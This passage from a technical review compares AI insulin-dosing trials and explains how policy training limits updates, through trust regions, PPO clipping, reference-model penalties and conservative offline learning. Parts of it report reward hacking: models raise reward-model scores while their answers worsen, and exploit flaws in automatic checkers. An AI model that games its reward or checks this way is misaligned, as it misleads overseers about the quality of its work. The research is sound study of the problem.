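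Newer trials have used software that does more of the analysis. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared a machine-learning system with senior specialists in three Chinese hospitals. The University of Virginia's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026) reports a trial in which an algorithm gave weekly advice based on two weeks of glucose-sensor readings. In the table, "time in range" is the share of the day that a patient's blood sugar is within safe limits.

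| Trial | Patients and length | Frequency of advice | Result with software | Result in comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergenstal and colleagues | 181, six months | About weekly | HbA1c fell 1.0 point | HbA1c fell 0.3 points |
| Nayak and colleagues | 32, eight weeks | Daily | 81% reached fasting target | 25% reached it |
| Ying and colleagues | 149, five days | Daily | Time in range 76.4% | Time in range 73.6% |
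| University of Virginia | 30, sixteen weeks | Weekly | Time in range rose from 54.1% to 75.3% | Rose from 50.2% to 55.3% |

The d-Nav result is the most convincing of these. Both groups had seven contacts with health professionals, so extra attention from staff doesn't explain the difference. Both also had 0.29 episodes of low blood sugar a month, so better control didn't come with more overshooting.

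In the voice-assistant trial, the software changed the insulin dose an average of 7.3 times over eight weeks, compared with 1.6 times in usual care. Half the patients using the assistant had reached their best dose by day 15, while fewer than half of those in usual care had reached theirs by day 56. There were 11 mild episodes of low blood sugar with the assistant, which responded by lowering the dose, and 10 in usual care. Patients using the assistant also took their insulin more reliably (83% versus 50%), so the daily conversation may have helped as much as the extra adjustments. With only 16 people in each group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

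Ying's trial compared the software with specialists who were already managing insulin on a ward with several glucose readings a day. With close monitoring and prompt attention in both groups, the software's advantage was 2.7 percentage points (confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0), smaller than in the other trials. The software was no worse than the specialists by the trial's standard, but not clearly better. This suggests that most of the gain in the outpatient trials came from adjusting doses more often rather than choosing each dose better, though the patients and settings were too different to be sure.

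A larger trial from 2026, led by Emma Wilmot of the University of Nottingham (HealthDay, *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Improves Blood Glucose Control in Type 2 Diabetes*, 2026), tested the effect of better monitoring directly. *CGM beats finger-prick testing in T2DM insulin trial* (Koehn, 2026) reports that 303 people adjusted their own insulin for 16 weeks, randomly assigned to use either a continuous glucose sensor or finger-prick tests. HbA1c started at 8.8% in both groups and fell to 8.0% with the sensor but only to 8.7% without it. A sensor maker funded the trial, and a sensor may also change what people eat. Still, in the Virginia comparison the algorithm's group had a sensor while the other group measured their own blood sugar, so a difference this large casts doubt on the Virginia figures as evidence for the algorithm.

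By contrast, all 319 people in the largest trial of automated pumps for type 2 diabetes had a sensor, whether they used a self-adjusting pump or kept to their existing insulin treatment. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports that after 13 weeks, HbA1c was 0.6 percentage points lower with the pump. Monitoring alone can't explain that difference, so the frequent automatic adjustments probably helped. In a bigger trial, with 1,085 people over a year, HbA1c fell from 8.96% to 7.24% with a dosing app and from 8.88% to 7.61% in the comparison group. But according to The Hospitalist, the app's users took a once-weekly insulin and the others took a daily one, so we can't tell what the app contributed.

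There is still little evidence on systems that learn. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched for randomised trials up to July 2026 and included only seven, most of them in type 1 diabetes. None showed an increase in severe low blood sugar, but small, short trials would easily miss a rare but serious harm.

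Together, these trials are good evidence for adjusting insulin often and watching the result. They are weaker evidence for keeping each step small, because none of them compared small steps with large ones taken equally often. The argument for small steps still rests mostly on calculations of how far a larger step could overshoot.

Designers can also change the pace as they learn. *Efficacy and Safety of an Intelligent Insulin-Dosing Decision Support System*, Sun Yat-sen University's registration of a 140-person trial, describes a system that recommends a dose every three days for the first two weeks and weekly after that. If the system proposes a change above a set limit, a nurse must follow up within 24 hours. That seems better than blocking large changes, since some patients will need one.

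### When a gradual start is the dangerous choice

Gradual adjustment assumes that the patient can safely wait for the next step. In several emergencies the patient cannot, and standard practice is to give a full dose at once.

In anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that can close the airway within minutes, an adult gets 0.3 to 0.5 mg of adrenaline into the thigh, and another dose after several minutes if the first doesn't work. Starting at a quarter of that and building up over three more injections could use up the time the patient has left. In septic shock, doctors give a full first dose of antibiotic, because a dose too low to kill the bacteria lets the infection spread while they wait to see the response. Prolonged seizures become harder to stop as they continue, so an inadequate first dose makes the second less likely to work. When a drug is causing a severe allergic reaction, doctors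 stop it outright.

These doses are jumps, but clinicians have given them to many patients, so the statistical reasons to distrust an option far from the current treatment hardly apply. Clinicians also monitor the patient continuously afterwards. An AI system that capped every first dose at a fraction of the usual one would be dangerous here, even if the same cap was sensible for insulin.

Norepinephrine is an intermediate case. Starting at a low dose causes little delay, but only if a nurse stays at the bedside to raise the drip every few minutes.

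## Trust regions: limiting how far a policy moves in training

Developers also have to choose between small steps and jumps when they train a policy. In each round, the current policy collects data, the system estimates which actions would have done better, and training changes the policy to favour them. Because the estimates are based on the current policy's data, they become less reliable the more the policy changes. A trust region is the set of policies close enough to the current one for the estimates to stay reliable, and several training methods are designed to keep each update inside it.

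### Why the estimates fail after a large update

Most of these methods use the advantage of an action, A(s, a), which is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, minus the value of following the current policy throughout. A positive advantage means that a single departure from the policy would help if later decisions stayed the same, but a large update changes those decisions too.

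Suppose doctors treat an illness in two stages and nearly always give the usual dose at both. In the rare exceptions, a higher dose at the first stage alone saves 2 more patients in 100, and so does a higher dose at the second stage alone. Raising both doses would be an overdose that kills 10 more patients in 100, but nobody has tried it. A learner extrapolating from these records will estimate that raising both saves 4 more patients in 100. Its greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated advantage, will therefore raise both doses and cause the 10 extra deaths.

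If the learner knew the true advantage of every action in every state, switching completely to the greedy policy would never make performance worse. In practice, the switch can do harm because the learner's estimates contain errors, which are hard to avoid in states the old policy rarely reached. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) points out that when a model can only approximate the values, its errors can make training oscillate or diverge even with infinite data. The usual remedy is to keep the new policy similar to the old one. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that similar policies lead to similar states, which makes one policy's value estimates a good guide to the other's performance.

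### Mixing in a little of the greedy policy

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proposed conservative policy iteration, which mixes a fraction α of the greedy policy into the old one:

π_new = (1 − α) π_old + α π_greedy

At each decision, the new policy follows the greedy policy with probability α and the old policy otherwise. In the two-stage example, the estimated gain is 4α patients per 100. The true gain has to allow for patients who get both higher doses, which happens with probability α²:

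2 × 2α(1 − α) − 10α² = 4α − 14α²

When α is small, α² is tiny, so the estimate is nearly right. The true gain is largest at α = 1/7, where it is about 0.29 patients per 100, and it becomes a loss when α exceeds 2/7.

Kakade and Langford proved a general bound of the same form. In a slightly simplified version, the new policy's true reward is at least its estimated reward minus 2εγα²/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor and ε is the greedy policy's largest average advantage, in absolute value, in any state. Because the estimated gain is proportional to α and the possible error is proportional to α², a small enough α guarantees an improvement whenever the estimated gain is positive.

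Even with a small α, a single dose change can be large. If α is 0.05 and the greedy action is to start norepinephrine at 0.786 mcg/kg/min, the mixed policy starts that full dose at one decision in twenty and otherwise follows the old policy.

### The TRPO bound

Mixed policies are awkward to use with neural networks. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee to any pair of policies by replacing α with a measure of the distance between them. Their method is known as TRPO, and its bound is

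η(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − C × D_max, where C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

- η(π_new) is the total discounted reward that the new policy would really earn on average.
- L(π_new) is the estimate of that reward from the old policy's data. It equals η(π_old) + Σ ρ(s) Σ π_new(a|s) A(s, a), summed over states and actions, where ρ(s) is the expected number of visits the old policy makes to state s, with later visits discounted.
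- D_max is the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any single state.
- ε is now the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state.
- γ is the discount factor.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the penalty constant C is 4 × 0.99/0.01² = 39,600. If the new policy's estimated gain is 0.1, the bound guarantees an improvement only when D_max is below 0.1/39,600, or about 0.0000025.

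The sepsis example, where clinicians gave a vasopressor 15% of the time and the learned policy 38%, shows how small that is. In the most favourable case, giving the drug has the maximum advantage of 1 in every state. Raising its probability by x in every state then gives an estimated gain of about 118x and a penalty of about 155,000x². The guaranteed gain is largest at x = 0.0004, which takes the policy from 15% to 15.04%. At the best guaranteed pace, moving from 15% to 38% would take about 370 rounds, each with fresh data.

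The bound is so strict because it covers the worst case, in which a small change in policy leads to states where the estimates are as wrong as possible. Most of the constant C comes from the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, where rewards more than a few dozen steps away hardly count, C is only 360.

Schulman and colleagues therefore took larger steps in practice by dropping the penalty and instead maximizing the estimated reward subject to a fixed limit on the KL divergence. A limit of 0.01, for example, would let vasopressor use rise from 15% to about 20.5% in one round. This gives up the guarantee, but they found that TRPO still tended to improve steadily when they used it to train policies for controlling simulated swimming, hopping and walking robots and for playing Atari games. An update that goes wrong in a simulator wastes computing time, and the mistake will show up in the next round's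 data.

They also limited the average divergence across states instead of the maximum, because a separate limit for every state is impractical. The average can hide a drastic change in a rare state. Suppose an update leaves a policy unchanged for 999 patients in 1,000, but raises the probability of the top dose from 5% to 95% for the remaining one. The divergence in that patient's state is 2.65, but the average is under 0.003, well within a limit of 0.01.

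### How PPO clips an update

TRPO's constrained problem is expensive to solve for a large network. In 2017, John Schulman and colleagues introduced a cheaper method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which has become the standard way to train language models by reinforcement learning. A round of PPO works as follows:

1. The current policy acts, and the system records each action and the probability the policy gave it.
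2. The system estimates each action's advantage. A popular variant for language models, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one answer out of four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, its advantage is 0.75 and theirs is −0.25. (GRPO often rescales these numbers.)
3. As training changes the policy, the system computes a ratio r for each recorded action, which is the action's new probability divided by its old one.
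4. Training maximizes the average of min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c) × A). The clip function replaces any r outside the range with the nearest end of the range, and c is typically 0.2.
5. After a few passes over the same data, the updated policy collects new data.

If an action's old probability is 0.10 and its advantage is positive, raising its probability improves the objective only until it reaches 0.12. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability helps only until it reaches 0.08. The clip has no effect on an action whose probability has moved the wrong way. For example, if the probability of an action with a positive advantage has fallen to 0.05, the unclipped term is the smaller of the two, so training still pushes the probability back up. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as two tests. PPO ignores an action only if its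 ratio is already outside the range and the update would push it further out.

PPO removes the incentive for a large change but doesn't forbid one. All actions share one network, so an update for one action can still push another's probability far outside the range. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that PPO does not make an update mathematically safe and can still fail if the advantages are wrong, the rewards are badly scaled or training makes too many passes over old data. Many implementations therefore also end the round early if the measured KL divergence grows too large, according to *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026).

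### Where clipping fails for language models

For a language model, each action is choosing the next token (a word or part of a word), and the state is all the text so far. One answer can involve thousands of choices from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, which causes three problems for clipping.

For long answers, the theoretical guarantee is too loose to be useful, because a change to an early token alters the context for every later one and the possible error grows with the square of the answer's length. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculate that for an answer of 4,096 tokens with a divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, the classical bound allows an error of 1,677 in a reward that can't exceed 1. They derive tighter bounds, the best of which is 4.1 in the same example. That is about 400 times smaller but still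 more than the largest possible reward, so it would rarely guarantee anything about a realistic update. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the same problem by setting stricter limits on early tokens and capping the total drift over an answer.

The second problem is that the ratio is a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two changes. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO blocks any further increase, although the probability has risen by only one percentage point. If a common token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81 and PPO allows the change, although the probability has fallen by 19 points. The KL divergence of the second change is about 19 times that of the first.

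Half the average of |r − 1| over the old policy's actions equals the total variation distance between the two policies, which is the amount of probability that has moved. But PPO applies its limit to the ratio r for one sampled token at a time, which *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes as a noisy single-sample estimate.

Strict limits on rare tokens also make a model less likely to produce new solutions. With c = 0.2, a token's probability can rise only from 0.08 to 0.096 in one round, even if the token began an unusually good solution. Training can then settle too early on a few answers that were already likely.

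The third problem is that language-model systems often use one program to generate answers and another to train on them. Small numerical differences between the programs can give the same token different probabilities, even when the model's parameters are identical. In models that send each token through only some of their parts, a tiny difference can change which parts the token uses, and its probability can change drastically. Suppose the generating program gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the training program gives it 0.9, a ratio of 900. If the answer was bad, PPO doesn't clip the update, because lowering the token's probability would move the policy back towards the old one. The numerical difference therefore produces an enormous update.

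### Limiting the shift in probability

Qi and colleagues replaced PPO's test of the ratio with a test of the divergence between the two policies. Their method, DPPO, ignores a token if the divergence is above a threshold and the update would move the token's ratio further from 1. Computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so they treat the choice as having only two outcomes, the sampled token or any other token. The total variation distance is then the change in the sampled token's probability. A version that tracked the 20 most likely tokens separately performed about the same.

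Qi and colleagues first tested stability on 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model could already solve, so a sound method should have reached almost 100% accuracy. DPPO did, but methods with no trust region eventually collapsed, even though each training step was tiny. Another method, which measured its trust region from probabilities recomputed by the training program instead of those of the program that generated the answers, also collapsed. DPPO collapsed too when they made the same change to it.

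The collapse came from very few updates. At most 0.5% of updates cut the probability of a token in a below-average answer by more than 0.5. Blocking only those updates was enough to keep training stable, but blocking only cuts of more than 0.8 was not. For this kind of failure, limiting rare, extreme changes may therefore matter more than making every update smaller.

In larger tests, they trained models with up to 30 billion parameters on about 13,000 mathematics problems and measured their scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. DPPO learned faster than GRPO and reached higher scores in all five setups, while the comparison methods were often unstable. In their follow-up, Zhou and colleagues changed the second test, which DPPO had kept from PPO. Suppose the probability of a good token has risen from 11% to 12%, while that of another token has risen from 60%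 to 80%. Raising the first token's probability further moves it away from its old value, but most of the extra probability comes from the second token, so the new policy as a whole moves closer to the old one. Their version of the test predicts whether the total divergence between the two policies will grow, and it improved training further.

Li, Liu and colleagues proposed a stricter method, trust region masking. If the two policies diverge by more than a threshold at any token, the method excludes the whole answer from training, because everything after that token depends on it. In a test on an 8-billion-parameter model, masking kept training stable, while training with PPO's clipping was less stable than training without it. A loose limit on the largest divergence and a loose limit on the average each failed alone but worked together.

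Long answers are more likely to break the limit. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking it, training discards about 5% of 500-token answers but 34% of 4,096-token answers, and so learns less from long reasoning. Li and colleagues suggest versions that correct for this. They also say that masking alone doesn't create a guarantee, because their bound requires the limit to hold for every text the model could produce, in which case there is nothing to mask. The share of answers that pass is useful mainly as a warning, and they recommend keeping it above 70%.

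A third method, *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), keeps PPO's clipping but adjusts the range to each token's old probability. It sets one limit on the KL divergence and calculates how far each token could move within it. With the recommended limit of 0.05, a token with an old probability of 0.08 can rise to about 0.19, compared with 0.096 under ordinary clipping. A token at 0.80 can rise to only about 0.905, compared with 0.96.

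The table gives each model's average score over 32 attempts at problems from three mathematics competitions. "Raised ceiling" is an earlier fix that lets every ratio rise to 1.28 instead of 1.2.

| Model | Ordinary clipping | Raised ceiling | BandPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.4% | 39.5% | 40.4% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 17.6% | 20.5% | 22.0% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 49.0% | 48.4% | 51.4% |
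| Llama, 8 billion | 44.1% | 46.6% | 47.4% |

The gains over ordinary clipping range from 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points. Part of the gain for the smallest model came from avoiding a collapse that occurred around step 340 in repeated runs with ordinary clipping. Limits of 0.03 and 0.10 both gave lower average scores than 0.05 on the two models where the researchers tried them, so a trust region can be too small as well as too large.

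These studies agree that training needs some limit and that the plain ratio is the wrong one, but they differ on how to treat rare tokens. BandPO is meant mainly to let the probabilities of rare tokens rise more, while Qi and colleagues found that relaxing only the upper limit on rare tokens barely sped up learning, and that relaxing both limits worked best. The limit doesn't have to depend on the old policy's probabilities. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without a trust region but stayed stable when training ignored tokens with extreme probabilities under the current policy. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics problems with checkable answers, and the main experiments behind masking, DPPO and BandPO don't compare the three methods.

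### Many small updates and the reference model

Limiting the size of each update doesn't prevent gradual drift, like that of the policy that raised its vasopressor use by two percentage points a round. If the updates all push in the same direction, the KL divergence from the starting point grows roughly with the square of the number of updates. A hundred updates with a divergence of 0.0001 each can produce a total divergence of about 1, rather than their sum of 0.01. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) observed this roughly quadratic growth when they trained language models with PPO in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

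To limit the total, developers often add a penalty for distance from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reference stays fixed, so the penalty keeps growing as the model drifts. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

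Suppose the reference model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, and B's reward is 2 points higher. The best policy gives B 14% of the time with β = 5, 45% with β = 1, and 86% with β = 0.5. If the reference model never gives an answer, neither does the best policy, however high that answer's reward. The same kind of penalty can keep a policy that learns from fixed records close to clinicians' practice.

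This penalty is most useful when the reward is unreliable. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores as the reward. The optimizer's curse also applies to these scores, because training searches a vast number of possible answers for the highest ones.

### When more reward makes a model worse

Gao and colleagues measured how far this goes in a study that shaped later work. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people's true preferences. They had it label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained GPT-3-type language models to maximize a smaller model's score and used the 6-billion-parameter model to score the results.

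The score that training maximized kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted it with

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and a and b depend on the reward model. To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

a − b log d − b = 0, so log d = a/b − 1

The peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the true reward is b × d. It falls back to its starting level at d = e^(a/b), which is e times as far, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the true reward peaks at 1.8 when the divergence is 20 and is back to zero when it reaches about 148. (The formula is unreliable very close to the start, where it gives an infinite slope.)

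Larger reward models and more training data allowed a higher true reward. A larger language model started with a higher true reward, but that reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model.

The same study gives a reason to doubt the reference-model penalty. At any given distance from the initial model, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that PPO's limit on each update, which slows the drift from the initial model, seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, but they could not explain why.

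Distance is also a poor guide to risk when developers compare different methods. Instead of training a model further, a developer can generate n answers and keep the highest-scoring one. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence from the initial model of only about 5.9, but reinforcement learning had to move the model much further for a similar effect. A divergence that is safe for one method may therefore be too large or needlessly small for another.

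Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a model should move given the amount of preference data. They derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the allowed KL divergence. A divergence of K corresponds roughly to choosing the best of e^K answers, and M comparisons contain only enough information to choose among a number of answers that grows with M. Once K passes about log M, moving further brings no more true reward and risks overoptimization. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

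To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the stand-in for true preferences and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M fitted the peak rewards very well. For the smallest reward model it explained 99.2% of the variation, but log M alone explained 99.0%. The difference between the two formulas was clearer for larger reward models. The tests covered picking the best of up to 8,192 answers and reweighting answers by their scores. Aouad and colleagues did not test policies trained by reinforcement learning, where Gao and colleagues had found that distance behaves differently.

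True reward can rise and then fall during training, but it can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on which answers the reward model gets wrong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so maximizing its score does no harm. Still, the decline is common enough to plan for. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in methods that learn directly from people's choices without a separate reward model, sometimes before the first pass through the training data is complete. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), models trained for clinical counselling earned steadily higher scores from their reward model while their answers got worse on a separate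 test. Adding penalties that changed during training postponed the decline and led to a higher peak.

A reference-model penalty can't correct a bad reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, since training still maximizes the same faulty score, but over a smaller set of policies. It also notes that some large training runs now omit the penalty, especially where a rule can check the answers, on the grounds that good reasoning may lie far from the initial model.

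The penalty can make results worse. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies training in which an automatic checker accepts correct answers but also some that exploit its flaws. In one setting, training without a strong penalty had made the exploits less common. A stronger penalty removed that benefit by pulling the model back towards its original mix of answers, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. Staying near a reference model is good advice only if the reference is better than the model that training would otherwise produce.

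### What these limits do not cover

Trust regions compare two policies in the same state, so they don't limit how far the recommended dose changes when a patient moves from one state to another. Small updates can even create an abrupt change. A policy might start with a 1% probability of recommending the top dose in one state and raise it by one percentage point in each round. No round has a KL divergence above 0.004, but after 98 rounds the probability is 99%. If the system reports only the most likely action, its advice switches to the top dose in a single round, near the middle of the 98.

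Even the strict TRPO guarantee is only that the total reward won't fall. If the reward has no penalty for abrupt dose changes, as in the original sepsis model, a policy could improve in every round while its dose changes became larger. Similarly, a coding assistant rewarded only for the quality of the finished program could improve steadily and still tell users to discard half-finished work.

The guarantee also applies only to the policy that came out of training, which may differ from the one people use. Companies often compress models to make them cheaper to run. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* that removing 20% of the channels in one type of layer reduced a trained agent's performance on a simulated shopping site to almost nothing. A hospital that compresses a dosing model would need to test the compressed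 version, even if every update in training was small.

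## Staying close to existing practice when learning from past records

Trust regions rely on fresh data after every update, which a system that learns only from hospital records doesn't get. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) points out that training a policy repeatedly on the same records, with each step limited relative to the last, produces the same policy as training with no limit. Offline methods therefore keep the learned policy close to the baseline policy or to the records.

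### Why nothing corrects an overrated action

Many learning methods estimate an action's value as the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. They pick that action using their own estimates, so an error in one state spreads to the states that lead to it.

Suppose three patients in some state received a very high dose and all survived, so the estimated survival is 100 in 100. If the true figure is 70 in 100, all three would still survive 34% of the time. The learner values the state as if every patient who reaches it will get the high dose and survive, so it also overrates any treatment that leads there. If each step leads reliably to the next and the discount factor is 0.99, an overestimate of 30 in this state still produces an overestimate of about 27 ten steps earlier.

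In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system would try the high dose and lower its estimate if patients died. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains that an offline learner can't make this correction. Further training doesn't help, because the records stay the same and the policy keeps moving towards whatever has the highest estimate, so the optimizer's curse applies at every step of treatment.

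### Copying the baseline where records are few

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposed a simple remedy, known as SPIBB:

1. Count how often each action occurs in each state.
2. Mark every action that has fewer records in that state than a chosen threshold.
3. Give each marked action the same probability that the baseline policy gives it.
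4. Give all the remaining probability in that state to the unmarked action with the highest estimated value.
5. Estimate the values again under the new policy, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

The table applies this to one state with a threshold of 20. The baseline probabilities come from a model fitted to many similar patients, so they don't exactly match the counts in this state.

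| Dose | Records | Baseline probability | Estimated survivors per 100 | Ordinary offline learning | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 400 | 0.80 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Higher | 60 | 0.17 | 74 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Highest | 3 | 0.03 | 100 | 1 | 0.03 |

Ordinary learning gives everyone the highest dose based on data from only three patients. SPIBB leaves the probability of giving that dose at 0.03 and assigns the remaining 0.97 to the better of the two well-recorded doses.

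That is still a drastic change. The KL divergence from the baseline is about 1.7, while a typical trust region might allow 0.01 per update. SPIBB limits changes only where records are scarce. It may be too permissive in this example, because the higher dose leads by 4 points but the standard error of that difference is about 6. The threshold excludes the least reliable estimates but doesn't test whether the higher dose is better. With a threshold of 100, the higher dose would also keep its baseline probability, and the new policy would be identical to the old one.

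Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant in which the probability of a rare action can fall below the baseline but not rise above it. If all three patients on the highest dose had died, this variant would cut that dose's probability from 0.03 to zero, while the original method would keep it at 0.03. The variant has no safety guarantee, but it did better in most tests. One reason is that a competent baseline tends to avoid bad actions, so the actions it rarely takes are often worse than average.

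### The guarantee and the tests

For the original method, Laroche and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true value of new policy ≥ true value of baseline + estimated gain − (4V/(1 − γ)) × √((2/N) × ln(2SA × 2^S/δ))

Here V is the largest possible value, γ the discount factor, N the threshold, S the number of states and A the number of actions.

Their first test was a grid of 25 squares where an agent chooses among four directions, sometimes slips, and scores 1 for reaching the far corner. With γ = 0.95, N = 20 and 95% confidence, the subtracted term is about 128, although no policy can score more than 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million records for each action in each square. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) likewise found that the guarantees of several such methods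 need huge amounts of data to be useful. SPIBB's test results are a better reason to trust it than its guarantee.

In the grid, the baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. In each of 100,000 runs, Laroche and colleagues generated a set of records, trained a policy on it and measured the result. Ordinary offline learning improved on the baseline on average, but its worst 1% of runs were catastrophic, sometimes even with many records, because the baseline had made some moves only once or twice. The ceiling variant stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1% of runs. A method that planned for the worst case was so cautious that it kept the agent in the middle of the grid, where records were densest, and ignored the goal.

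When the records came from random moves instead, ordinary learning became safe with 100 recorded runs. This suggests that the main problem had been uneven coverage rather than too little data.

Laroche and colleagues then varied the quality of the baseline in randomly generated problems with 50 states. When the baseline was nearly optimal, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs. When it was poor, ordinary learning was safer and did better on average, while SPIBB was too cautious when data was limited. In a simulated helicopter task, a standard neural-network method did worse than the baseline on average. A version with SPIBB did better than the baseline on average, and with a threshold of at least 8 it also did better in the worst tenth of runs.

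### An error budget instead of a threshold

With a threshold of 20, an action with 19 records can't gain any probability, while one with 21 can take over the state. Nadjahi and colleagues replaced this cutoff with a budget. In each state, the new policy π must satisfy

Σ e(a) × |π(a) − b(a)| ≤ ε

where b is the baseline, ε is the budget and e(a) is an error estimate that shrinks with the square root of the number of records.

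In the three-dose example, setting e(a) to 1/√records gives errors of 0.05, 0.13 and 0.58. With a budget of 0.1, the learner can move 0.56 of the probability from the usual dose to the higher dose, or 0.16 to the highest dose. It chooses the second move because the estimated gain is 4.8 survivors per 100, compared with 2.2 for the first. The share of patients given the highest dose rises from 3% to 19% on the evidence of three survivors. If that dose's true survival rate is only 40 in 100, about five more patients per 100 would die.

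In Nadjahi and colleagues' tests, the softer method was safer than SPIBB and performed better on average. But Scholl and colleagues showed that Nadjahi and colleagues' proof of its safety depends on a false assumption, that uncertainty about the next step is never much greater than uncertainty about the present one. For example, if 100 patients receive a treatment and then split evenly among four conditions, each condition has only 25 records and the error doubles. With a discount factor above 0.71, an even split between two conditions is enough to break the assumption.

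Scholl and colleagues restored the guarantee by requiring that, in every state, the new policy also do at least as well as the baseline, judged by the average results that followed each action in the records. But this corrected method performed best with δ = 1, where the guarantee holds with a probability of at least zero and is therefore empty. Another of their versions, which has no guarantee, performed best in the SPIBB family. It counts only increases in the probability of uncertain actions against its budget.

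### Lowering the estimates instead

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the policy free to choose any action but lowers the estimated value of actions that the records don't support. Q is the usual symbol for the value of an action in a state. Kumar and colleagues train Q to minimise

α × (average Q of the actions the new policy would choose − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ × average squared error on the records

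The last term is the ordinary training loss, which fits Q to the recorded rewards plus the estimated value of what follows. The α term is a penalty that lowers the estimated value of actions the new policy favours and raises that of actions people took. When the new policy matches what people did, these two effects cancel out.

For a single state with a separate value for each action, the minimum is at

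Q(a) = original estimate − α × (π(a)/b(a) − 1)

where b(a) is now the action's share of the records. Suppose the policy in training always picks the highest dose, which accounts for 3 of 463 records. With α = 0.2, its value falls by 0.2 × (463/3 − 1), or about 31 points, from 100 to 69. The other two doses each gain 0.2, so the higher dose now leads with 74.2. As the policy moves towards that dose, the penalty moves with it.

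Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, CQL's estimate of the value of the policy as a whole is no higher than the true value, though it can still overrate individual actions. In their experiments on simulated control tasks, CQL often achieved two to five times the final reward of earlier offline methods. It was also the only method tested that beat plain imitation on several datasets collected from people.

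The penalty depends on an action's share of the records rather than the number of records. If the state had 46,300 records and 300 of them were for the highest dose, the penalty would still be 31 points, even though 300 patients are enough for a fairly reliable estimate. SPIBB would let the policy use that dose freely. Kumar and colleagues note that the α needed for their guarantee falls as data grows, so a developer can lower it. But a single α covers every state, and a value that suits a common state may be too small for a rare one.

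### Familiar actions that lead to unfamiliar patients

A policy can choose a familiar action at every step and still leave a patient in a condition the records don't cover. Suppose clinicians withhold fluid in 20% of four-hour periods, independently each time. Withholding it once is common, but only about 6 patients in 100,000 would go without it for six periods in a row. A policy that always withholds fluid would put every patient in that group. Kumar and colleagues warned in 2020 that a policy might encounter unfamiliar states in use.

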